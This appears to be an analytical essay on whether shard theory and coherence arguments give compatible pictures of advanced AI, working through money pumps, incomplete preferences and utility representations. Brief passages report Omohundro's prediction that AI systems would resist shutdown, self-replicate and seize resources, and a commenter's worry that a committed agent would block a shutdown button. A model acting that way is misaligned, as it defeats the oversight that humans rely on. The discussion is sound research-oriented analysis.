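# Shard-like internals and coherent behaviour: whether two pictures of advanced AI are compatible

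## Two pictures of an advanced AI and the claim that both can be true

Predictions of how a very capable artificial intelligence would act often start from one of two pictures. In the older picture, the system acts as though it had a single goal, scoring every possible outcome and choosing the action with the best score on average. Support for this picture comes from coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent whose choices do not fit that pattern will sometimes end up worse off by its own standards. In the newer picture, shard theory, a trained system's decisions come from many learned influences, called shards, each active only in some circumstances.

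Some writers think the two pictures are compatible, even though they appear to conflict, because the older one describes how a capable agent behaves and the newer one describes the internal mechanisms that produce that behaviour.

An everyday example shows how both pictures could be true. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, quotes an example from Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, of someone who cares about dogs and diamonds. Suppose this person is a woman who fosters dogs and collects stones, with a fixed monthly budget to cover both. Of the two, she thinks only about dogs at the kennels and only about diamonds at the jeweller's. After a few bad months, she has also got into the habit of checking a spreadsheet before she buys anything, to see what she would have to give up.

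Her accountant, who sees only the bank statements, finds that she never gives up more dog care for a stone than the stone is worth to her. He can predict her spending quite well by assuming that she maximises one quantity, to which dogs and diamonds each contribute a certain amount. Her sister, who goes along on the outings, sees two enthusiasms and a habit but no single quantity, which is consistent with what the accountant finds.

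Without the spreadsheet things could go worse. She might sell a stone to take on another dog, then give up the dog a week later to buy the stone back, and finish the month where she began, less the dealer's margin. (A series of trades like this, each acceptable when she makes it, is a money pump.)

### Utility, policy and reinforcement

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers represent which outcomes the agent would choose over others, not how much pleasure it would get from them. When outcomes are uncertain, the numbers also represent how large a risk the agent would take to get a given outcome.

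The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Suppose the woman values a month's care for one dog at 10 and a particular small diamond at 40. She has £200 left, enough for either two months' care or entry to a prize draw with a 30 per cent chance of winning the diamond. The care is worth 2 × 10 = 20 to her and the draw has an expected value of 0.3 × 40 = 12, so she pays for the care. If the chance were 60 per cent, the draw would be worth 24 and she would enter it.

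An expected utility maximiser is any agent whose choices all maximise the expected value of some single utility function. It need not calculate that value or store the utilities anywhere. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) reconstructs an argument that Rohin Shah had disputed and states the advice behind this idea: whatever you care about, you do best to give those things consistent numerical values and maximise their expected sum.

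A policy is the complete record of what an agent would do. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the broadest version of the idea, in which a policy gives the agent's action for every possible history of the universe, including the many that never happen. The accountant has a few dozen entries from the woman's policy and guesses the rest. A behavioural description of a system describes its policy, while an implementation-level description covers the computations that produce that policy.

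Reinforcement belongs to the second of these levels. In *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, David Udell (2022) starts from a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers) and a schedule that pairs states of the world with reinforcement events. Developers determine when those events occur, either by writing a rule or by having human overseers deliver them. Some events strengthen the computations that ran shortly before them, making those computations more likely to run again on similar inputs, and other events weaken them. Udell applies the same scheme to people, in whom innate circuits beneath the cortex determine when reinforcement occurs. A shard is a computation that reinforcement has built up and that now influences decisions whenever its triggering context is present. By this definition, the woman's fondness for dogs is a shard, and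 her spreadsheet habit could be one too.

### The compatibility claim

Bales (2023) sets out the older picture's reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* before examining it. If an agent doesn't decide by maximising expected utility, someone could offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss of something it values. A sophisticated system is unlikely to be exploitable in this way, because that would plausibly get in the way of acting competently. Sophisticated systems are therefore likely to be expected utility maximisers, and we should expect an artificial general intelligence (a system that can handle roughly the range of tasks people can) to behave as if it were one. Bales says Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired the argument.

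There is nothing in this about what the system contains. The view that the two pictures are compatible begins from that silence, and it has four parts:

- (P1) Coherence arguments constrain an agent's behaviour, not its internals.
- (P2) They bind fully only in the capability limit, the idealised case in which an agent misses no gain that its options and information allow.
- (P3) Shard theory describes a trained system's internals, not its behaviour.
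- (P4) So nothing observable separates the two pictures.

The way proponents word the arguments is good evidence for P1. *There are no coherence theorems* quotes several of them, including one statement that any system either "acts like an expected utility maximizer" or throws resources away. The essay's thesis is that no theorem of the advertised kind exists. P1 could still be true if the essay is right, since it concerns only the sort of thing the arguments would constrain if they worked. DragonGod makes the same distinction in a question to other forum users, included in *All of DragonGod's Comments + Replies*, which asks for the best arguments that expected utility maximisers are adequate models of powerful AI systems, "descriptive if not mechanistic". A descriptive model only has to get a system's choices right, while a mechanistic one must also get its parts right.

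P2 has similar support. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in a reply on DragonGod's page, writes that "coherence theorems are about ideal agents", and that a separate body of theory about selection has to explain how more coherent agents come about. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* offers a way to think about how far a real mind is from the ideal. It counts down from perfectly efficient agency, so a mind is more coherent the less it wastes, the less available utility it misses, and the fewer openings it gives others to exploit it.

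P2 protects the claim from easy counterexamples. The example of the woman before she had her spreadsheet does not refute the coherence picture, because she was well short of the limit. But every real system is short of the limit to some degree, so a defender who relies on P2 gives up exact predictions about any particular system today.

P3 fits Udell's description of shards as subcircuits of a network that a given input activates. If P1 and P3 are both right, the two pictures concern different questions, and P4 seems to follow, even for an observer who can inspect the system's internals. Inspection might show that there are no shards, which would count against shard theory. It could not bring shard theory into conflict with the coherence arguments, because on P1 those arguments leave the internals unspecified.

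### Who has said something like it

The four parts are a reconstruction. The writers who come closest have each put forward a piece of it, usually in passing.

Udell's statement is the best known of these and the most direct. Udell writes that shards are "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents", not an alternative to utility functions. Udell argues that no brain could hold a full utility function, because it ranks whole possible worlds. A brain can hold a rough compression of that ranking, split into a few shards, each of which represents one term of the function and responds to things the agent can perceive. The larger shards share one body and can affect the world only through it, so Udell treats them as parties to a negotiation. "In the limit of perfect negotiation", their joint pursuits would resemble maximising a single blended utility function, within the agent's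 bounds.

Below that limit, Udell expects the kind of trouble humans have. For example, a man alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A coalition of his other shards keeps him away from anything that would trigger the alcoholic shard, until one day he comes across a drink and that shard takes over. Udell's version therefore includes P2, and the skill that must reach its limit is internal bargaining. It is weaker than P4 because Udell says only that the shards' joint behaviour would "resemble" maximisation in an ideal case, and leaves open how close any actual network comes. Udell also writes that the whole programme will probably not succeed.

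A commenter on LessWrong, the online forum that has hosted much of this debate, came at the matter from the coherence side. The comment answers people who cite shard theory as a reason to doubt that advanced systems will be expected utility maximisers. Its author cannot see how to get from "trained agents have a variety of contextual influences" to "trained agents are not expected utility maximisers" without first rebutting the arguments for why maximising is good. And someone who had rebutted those arguments would have no further need of shards. Different influences at different times can "all add up to coherence". Training might well reinforce one influence that does the adding up, namely a tendency to think about coherence so as not to give away resources at random. (This is the spreadsheet again.)

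The commenter says the other side could still object by defining "expected utility maximiser" so strictly that it excludes a system that is almost optimal, or one that switches between regimes of maximisation, but thinks this would be silly. But excluding systems that switch makes a difference. A system that maximises one thing on Mondays and another on Tuesdays is a maximiser in the commenter's loose sense, yet it lacks strong coherence. DragonGod defines strong coherence, roughly, as decision-making that is well described as maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. The commenter and the shard theorists could therefore agree that influences "add up" and still expect different behaviour.

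One reply to DragonGod's essay lists five statements that the commenter thinks can all be true together. The first four are that goal-directedness is natural in the agents people will build, that it takes the form of shards in learning-based agents, that growing coherence looks like shards ceasing to interfere with one another, and that agents will tend to resolve the inconsistencies they notice in what they care about. These fit the compatibility claim easily, but the fifth limits it. It says that such agents will neither need nor want to become global utility maximisers, since that would mean rewriting themselves against their existing preferences. Turner's remark about dogs and diamonds makes a similar point. He treats utility as a measuring stick that in some situations helps him stop his shards from wasting resources, but denies that using it gives him one utility function for all contexts.

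In *ricraz's shortform*, Richard Ngo writes that shard theorists are so focused on rebutting the idea of a rational maximiser that they neglect the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of them. The compatibility claim does not answer this question either. It allows that a collection of shards may behave like a maximiser in the limit, but does not explain what would lead it to do so.

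### What hangs on the answer

If P4 holds, the dispute is only about words. A researcher who talks of shards and one who talks of utility functions will expect the same actions from the same system, and they can use whichever vocabulary is more convenient. If P4 fails, at least one of the pictures can be wrong about how a system will act, and so can people who plan around it.

DragonGod disagrees that both pictures can be true, writing in the discussion under the essay that maximising one simple utility function and running heuristics left behind by past reinforcement "seem to make pretty different predictions about the future (especially in the extremes)". The essay, which its author labels low-confidence speculation, argues that most safety work on strongly coherent agents would therefore not apply to the systems people actually build. It also argues that instrumental convergence, the thesis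 that similar means, such as gaining resources, are useful for most goals, would need rethinking. Another participant replies that both the AI that kills humanity, if one does, and the AI that saves it will be strongly coherent maximisers of expected utility. That participant takes little comfort in the looser structure of today's systems, because someone could use them to build a strongly coherent one.

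Udell's hopes for safety also depend on the shards reaching a bargain that lasts. Udell argues that if training can put even a few human-value shards into a system alongside many alien ones, those few will bargain on humanity's behalf as the system gets smarter, and that giving human values even a small share of the blended utility function would be worth a great deal.

Suppose the woman with the dogs and the diamonds comes into a fortune and moves to a city with many jewellers and no kennels nearby. Her accountant, who credits her with one utility function, expects her to keep spending money on dogs, even from a distance. Her sister suspects that her fondness for dogs depends on seeing them, so she will now seldom act on it and will spend most of the money on diamonds. P4 implies that the two should make the same forecast. If P4 is false, one of them may be wrong about where the money will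 go.

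## What coherence arguments prove

Two lines of reasoning could justify ascribing a single utility function to an agent, and writers on AI have often confused them. The first is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which shows that such a function exists whenever the agent's preferences meet four conditions. The second is the coherence argument, according to which an agent whose preferences break one of these conditions stands to lose by it. Philosophers still dispute whether this argument works for all four conditions.

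### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y". The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. The four conditions, or axioms, are:

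- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery Z preserves the preference, so that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of X and Z is worse than Y.

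A preference relation meets all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), where EU is expected utility calculated with u.

The woman's case shows where the numbers come from. Suppose the diamond has the value 1 and going home with nothing has the value 0, and she must choose between a month's care for one dog and a draw for the diamond. With her earlier utilities (10 for the care, 40 for the diamond), she takes the care when the chance of winning is 20 per cent and the draw when it is 30 per cent. At 25 per cent she is indifferent, so the care gets the value 0.25. By independence, she is also indifferent to swapping the care for that draw inside any larger lottery. Every lottery is then equivalent for her to some overall chance of the diamond, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance. Multiplying these values by 40 gives her earlier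 utilities. Either scale works, because her choices stay the same if every utility is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount.

The 25 per cent mark depends on completeness. Without completeness, there could be a range, perhaps from 15 to 40 per cent, in which she prefers neither the care nor the draw and isn't indifferent between them, so no single number would represent the care.

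The theorem holds regardless of what produces the relation ≽, which could belong to a person, a firm or a neural network. It also doesn't involve trade or loss. If her preferences break an axiom, it follows only that no such function exists, and a further argument is needed to show why that is bad for her.

### A money pump with numbers

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough attempt to show it, and begins with a job offer in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers A to B, an associate professorship at $5,500, because the extra prestige costs her little. For the same reason, she prefers B to C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is now large. She bribes the dean with $20 to swap A for C, then pays him another $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to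 swap B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. No utility function can represent her preferences, since u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A).

A candidate who knew the whole scheme in advance could avoid losing money. Suppose only the last swap costs money. She can work out that once she holds B she will pay to get A back, so accepting B means ending up with A and $20 less. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C and pays nothing.

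Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to leave her with A and make no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that too, C for A. She knows that she would accept C at the last step, so at the second step she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first step, then, she is choosing between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. If A is worth at least $20 more to her than B, she pays. She does so despite her foresight, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

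This is a good argument against cycles, but as Mongin points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012), preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent in the first two comparisons but not in the last. That violates transitivity, but there is no cycle of strict preferences for the dean to exploit. Gustafsson has further pumps for such cases, but they take completeness as already established.

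### Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's versions

*The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007) brought the argument into AI safety. Omohundro defines a vulnerability as a way of losing resources without any benefit, and argues that an agent with no vulnerabilities must have preferences that a utility function can represent. He concludes that systems able to improve themselves will converge on an architecture based on von Neumann's work on microeconomics. This conclusion concerns a system's internals, so it goes beyond P1, the claim that coherence arguments constrain only behaviour. Omohundro (2008) built on this work to argue that even a chess-playing robot, unless it is designed with great care, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

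In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky makes claims only about behaviour. His example is a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. Suppose Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has none in between. An observer could equally well describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. If no price fitted his choices, he could save more people with the same money (ignoring options too large for what remains of his budget). Yudkowsky adds that this proves nothing about a number in Robert's head. Robert may think it taboo to price a life and just keep adjusting how he spends the money until he can't save more people.

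Another of Yudkowsky's examples doesn't assume a single goal. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she is worse off by 3 apples however she values apples relative to oranges. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy does better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

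Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox to argue for independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first with every chance of winning halved, so no utility function fits both preferences. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, set to the $1 million gamble, and a coin that decides whether the gamble takes place. Before the toss, the subject faces the second pair, so she pays a penny to move the switch to $5 million. If the gamble goes ahead, she faces the first pair and pays another penny to move it back.

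This pump only works on someone who reconsiders after the toss. If she leaves the switch alone, she pays one penny for the gamble she wanted at the outset. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, argues on related grounds that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable, so completeness is not the only axiom in dispute. The post points to research on "updateless" agents, which carry out the plan that looked best before they learned how events turned out.

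In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs of one. He refers readers to the mathematical literature for the theorems themselves.

### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the results usually cited for the claim that any agent whose choices don't fit expected utility maximisation is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Thornley finds that none of them proves the claim.

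| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that meet certain axioms have an expected utility representation | Any link between breaking the axioms and losing out |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
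| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms work like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any link to loss |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to proving what coherence arguments claim, and Yudkowsky calls it the real argument. But it does not apply to agents that violate completeness.

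A commenter on the essay replied with a small theorem of the kind that Thornley had said did not exist. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching from any possible world to any other. If no sequence of switches can drain money from it, its prices contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but observed that it rules out only cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, as the commenter had already said, because it gives the agent a price for every pair of worlds. The two ended up agreeing about what the theorems establish and disagreeing only about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or just left an assumption unstated.

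Conversely, maximising expected utility may not guarantee that an agent avoids dominated acts. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* shows that, in a countably infinite setting, an act can have the same expected utility as another act that dominates it. A maximiser would then have no reason to avoid the dominated act. The post describes the implications for AI as speculative, and the problem arises only when acts tie in expected utility, so it matters less than the gap over completeness.

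### Why completeness is the weak premise

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can do neither, even though it has to do something when faced with the choice. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But a person torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may well stay torn when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with any such gap is not an expected utility maximiser.

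Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps. A collector who holds the egg swaps it for the album, then swaps the album for the egg less $1. She has no preference against either swap, but together they leave her a dollar poorer. However, her preferences don't require the second swap, and Thornley gives her a policy that rules it out, which is never to choose an option strictly worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the egg, so she won't accept the egg less $1, and she keeps the album without ever acting against a preference.

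Thornley shows that this policy never leaves her without a permitted option if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one. She passes up X only if some later option, say C, isn't worse than X. When she gets there she can take C, unless another option B is better than C. In that case she takes B, which is also permitted, because if B were worse than X, then by transitivity C would be too.

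Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump forces nothing, and constructs one that does. The collector again starts with the egg, and a dollar or two either way does not close the gap between egg and album. She faces up to four choices:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg, or go on.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg, or go on.
3. Take the album, or go on.
4. Take the album less $1, or keep the egg and pay nothing.

At the fourth choice she might do either. If she goes on at the third, she could therefore end up with the album less $1 when she could have had the album, and she can't get anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent avoids a risk like that, so she would take the album at the third choice. Her second choice is then between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she might take either. Going on at the first choice is therefore risky in the same way, because she might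 lose $2 and can't get anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the egg for free by going on three times.

Thornley's policy protects her. If she has passed up the album, she won't take the album less $1 at the end, so she can safely go on at the third choice. If she has refused to pay $1, she won't pay $2. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, the Conservative Approach (follow your plan as long as you don't prefer to abandon it). He grants that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but denies that rationality does. He argues that at the fourth choice the album is gone and what she passed up earlier is a sunk cost. Only what she can still get should matter, and she has no preference between those two options.

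He may be right about what rationality requires, but the argument about AI requires a reason to predict that advanced systems won't have such a policy. An agent with gaps has good reasons to adopt one, since it protects the agent from every pump of this kind without making it worse off by its own standards. Cyclic preferences are different. To escape the dean's second scheme by sticking to a plan, the candidate would have to turn down contract C at the last step while preferring it to the one in her hand, whereas the collector never has to turn down a preferred option.

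### Petersen's theorems and the replies to them

*Why Not Subagents* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent without dominated strategies must be a utility maximiser. One objection in the discussion of the post is that it considers only one rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, a short-sighted veto. Under this rule, the agent refuses any swap that would leave it worse off by at least one of its several utility functions, as if each of its parts had a veto. Suppose an agent with the egg is offered the album for it, and then the egg plus $1 for the album. An agent following the rule refuses the first swap and misses the dollar, while one that looks two steps ahead makes both swaps and gains it.

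Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops this kind of reply into a set of theorems. Petersen distinguishes an unexploitable agent, whose preferences never force it to take a sure loss, from an opportunistic one, which meets the stronger condition of never accepting a sure loss or forgoing a sure gain. Under Petersen's choice rule, the agent takes the plans it now finds acceptable, rules out any that were strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point, and picks any of the rest. Following this rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

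The rule is enough for opportunism when the agent knows what each choice leads to. When there are chance events, the rule is still enough for an agent that picks the best-looking plan afresh at every step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from its own later choices doesn't need that condition. Throughout, Petersen assumes only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, which is a weaker assumption than transitivity.

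If an agent with gaps in its preferences ended up acting exactly like one without them, the theorems would matter much less. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and gives two answers. When the agent knows the structure of its choices in advance, Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, an onlooker can predict where it will stop, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary. When unforeseen options turn up, the agent's preferences can become more complete, but Petersen proves a limit on this. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none in different classes, its choice will always stay arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

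A critic in the comments thinks that this defines the problem away, because once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, all the trammelling has happened at the start. The critic is concerned about Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build systems that don't resist being shut down. A system that has committed to a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button may work to prevent anyone from pressing it. On the question of compatibility, both views can be right. An agent with gaps may be indistinguishable from a maximiser over a single run but still differ from one over its whole policy, because it might have chosen either the egg or the album, and adding a dollar to one of them wouldn't have settled the choice.

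Another commenter, under Thornley's essay, finds completeness reasonable and asks for one concrete case of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Petersen's theorems show that such a system need not waste anything, but they don't supply a concrete case or show that anyone's training methods would produce one.

### What "in the capability limit" adds

Under P2, coherence arguments apply with full force only to agents at the capability limit. How strongly they apply to less capable agents depends largely on who is supposed to be exploiting those agents.

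Gustafsson's argument doesn't require anyone to actually be exploited. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in any possible situation, however unlikely, and he says he isn't trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful. That is a reasonable way to argue about rationality, but it doesn't predict what will happen to someone with cyclic preferences, because a candidate who has them loses her $60 only if she meets a corrupt dean.

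Yudkowsky's argument requires that incoherent agents actually lose something, but it doesn't require a swindler to exploit them. The loss can be time, as in Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and spends the day in taxis. It could also be a penalty in training. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes numerical penalties for language models, which are zero whenever some consistent set of beliefs or preferences could account for a model's answers. A developer who trained on such a penalty would push the model towards coherence without anyone exploiting it. The pressure would apply only to the kinds of choice that the penalty covered, and it would not favour one objective over another, just as any consistent ranking of the three cities would end the traveller's circular trips.

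The capability limit removes the need for any of this, because an agent at the limit misses no gain in any situation it could face. This rules out cycles but not preferential gaps, since Petersen's agent also forgoes no sure gain and still has no utility function. A defender of P2 could say that this agent does miss gains if a gain means an increase in expected utility, but that definition assumes the utility function the argument was meant to establish. On the ordinary meaning of "gain", agents at the limit include some that are not expected utility maximisers as well as those that are, so P2 needs completeness as a separate assumption.

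In some cases, an agent also can't reach the limit. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers, each a little better than the last, in which anyone who accepts them all ends up paying. Wherever an agent stops, it could have had more by accepting one more offer. He argues that forgoing a sure benefit here isn't irrational, but paying for what one could have kept for free is. This distinction is lost if the ideal agent is defined as one that misses no gain.

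Claims about systems short of the limit are more modest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the arguments don't show that advanced systems must be coherent. They do suggest that systems which are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure to become more coherent, and perhaps more goal-directed. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to see the waste that remains in a very capable machine, so it will look coherent to them. That may well be true, but coherence in this sense depends partly on what the observer can detect.

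### Whether incoherent agents have reason to reform

Even a modest pressure towards coherence needs a mechanism, and the obvious candidate is that the agent notices its losses and corrects its preferences. Katja Grace has asked whether an incoherent agent has any more reason to become coherent than to become less so. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will sell four apples at $1 each and use the money to buy two at $2 each, and it will just as willingly trade from two apples back to four. Through trades it accepts, it can get from almost any holding to almost any other, so it seems to value them all the same, much as anything follows from a contradiction in logic. It could equally well count becoming more coherent or becoming less coherent as an improvement.

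The dean's candidate is in a similar position. She has lost $60, which she considers bad, but she lost it in three steps that she considered improvements. Grace sees no obvious reason for her to revise her preferences because of the total loss while ignoring the steps. Grace also notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem indifferent between everything and seem to grow more coherent with time. She suspects that the damage from incoherence might sometimes be limited to one part of an agent's preferences. If so, and if the candidate values money consistently elsewhere, she could use those other preferences to judge that going through the cycle and losing $60 for nothing was a mistake.

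Grace's defence of a force towards coherence fits this. On this account, the arguments restrict combinations of outward behaviour and internal features, where the internal features are roughly the criteria by which an agent decides. An agent therefore isn't coherent just because some consistent story can be found for what it did. This makes P1 somewhat harder to defend, since the force now depends partly on the agent's internal features.

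Experiments suggest that people don't always remove a conflict when they notice it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) asked subjects which axioms they endorsed and which gambles they preferred, then let them revise any answers that might clash. Of the violations they could clearly interpret, roughly 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. They could classify almost half of the subjects. Of these, about 24 per cent behaved like expected utility maximisers, 24 per cent made occasional mistakes, and 52 per cent rejected the axioms as a standard for their choices. People choosing between gambles are a poor guide to machines, and the stakes may have been too low to change anyone's mind. Still, the results count against the idea that any agent that sees its own incoherence will want to fix it.

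Selection from outside can make agents more coherent even if they want nothing and never see a reason to be coherent. This can happen if developers keep the systems that waste least, or if competitors drive out the ones that waste most. But selection works only on losses that actually occur. The woman's spreadsheet stops her wasting money in trades she has already faced, but her preferences may still have cycles or gaps where nobody has yet offered her a trade.

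## What counts as coherent behaviour

Cycles and gaps are features of preferences, but the compatibility claim is about what systems do. Before anyone can call a system's behaviour coherent, they have to decide what counts as an outcome, whose aims to judge the behaviour by, and whether those aims may change with time or place. Writers on AI have answered these questions differently, which has left three notions of coherent behaviour in use. (A state, below, is a snapshot of the world at one moment. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions up to some moment.)

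- Representability: there is some utility function over whole histories that the system's policy maximises.
- Non-domination: the system never ends up worse off, by its own aims, than other choices open to it would have left it.
- Strong coherence, in DragonGod's sense: the system approximately maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states, so its final goals never change.

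The notions differ on whether a robot that only twitches, a thermostat, a chess program and the woman with the dogs and the diamonds behave coherently.

| | Representability | Non-domination | Strong coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching robot | Yes | Depends on whether it has aims | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Depends on whether it has aims | Yes, for the temperature at its sensor |
| Chess program | Yes | Largely, if its aim is to win | Yes, within the game |
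| Woman before the spreadsheet | Yes | No | No |
| Woman with the spreadsheet | Yes | Yes, in the trades she has met so far | Doubtful |

### A utility function for any policy

The first column contains only "yes" because of a construction that Rohin Shah uses against the idea that coherence arguments show advanced AI will pursue goals. Take any policy, and for every history h and action a define

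U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility U of a run is the sum of the scores at its steps. Following the policy scores 1 at every step, and no other way of acting can score more, so the policy maximises U.

Suppose the robot acts three times, and each time it twitches either left (L) or right (R). Its builder tossed a coin to fill in what it does after each possible history:

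- At the start: L.
- After L: R. After R: R.
- After LL: L. After LR: R. After RL: L. After RR: L.

At the first step, U assigns 1 to L and 0 to R, and the robot twitches left. After L, and again after LR, U assigns 1 to R, and the robot twitches right. The run LRR therefore scores 3. Of the other seven runs, LLL, LRL and RRL score 2, LLR, RLL and RRR score 1, and RLR scores 0. If someone forced the robot to start with R, it would still score highest by following the table from there.

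The construction needs a small change to handle actions that end the run. Suppose the policy is to jump off the workbench at once, which breaks the robot. Jumping scores 1, but staying scores 0 and then leaves two more steps in which to score points. If U assigns 0 to everything after the first departure from the policy, jumping scores highest again.

The same method yields a utility function for a thermostat, for a chess program that loses every game, and for the woman's trades before she had the spreadsheet. It works even for an agent that can be money-pumped, because a cycle needs the same option to come up twice and a whole history never does. Contract A at the outset and contract A after three bribes belong to different histories, and the dean's candidate might prefer the one with the bribes. Grace gives a more ordinary example, in which a traveller pays an airline to fly to Paris and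 then pays it again to fly home. The airline hasn't money-pumped the traveller, who wanted to spend time in Paris.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's argument in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but objects that Shah misses an important connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goal-directed behaviour. As Grace points out, the disagreement is about more than the word "goal-directed". Plenty of behaviour is harmless, so a kind of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour can't be a reason to expect danger.

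If coherence means representability, the compatibility claim is true but trivial. Every network has a policy, with or without shards, and every policy maximises some utility function. No observation could count against the coherence picture, so none could bring it into conflict with shard theory. The woman's accountant would also have no basis for his forecast. Many utility functions over histories fit all of her bank statements so far. After her move to the city without kennels, some of them are maximised by paying for dogs from a distance and others by buying diamonds, and representability gives him no reason to pick one over another.

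### Grace's argument for a force

Non-domination rules out behaviour only if the system's aims come from something other than that behaviour. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 21 degrees and the cooling on above 19. In a room at 20 degrees it runs both, which wastes electricity, but saving electricity is the householder's aim, not the thermostat's. A chess program more plausibly has an aim, because its developers specified what counts as winning. By that standard, moving a knight out and back for no reason wastes two moves. The woman certainly has aims, and she acted against them before she had the spreadsheet.

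Shah's argument shows that no behaviour is logically impossible for a maximiser. Grace first replies that coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. This seems right, but it shows only that a force towards goal-directed behaviour could exist, and such a force would have nothing to correct if every creature already counts as coherent.

Her argument depends mainly on the premise that coherence is relative to a creature's actual preferences and beliefs. She imagines a twitching creature called Alex whose preferences don't rank this particular sequence of twitches highest. If Alex can notice that and change itself, it will, and its behaviour will then change, even though an observer could have described the twitching as maximising some utility function.

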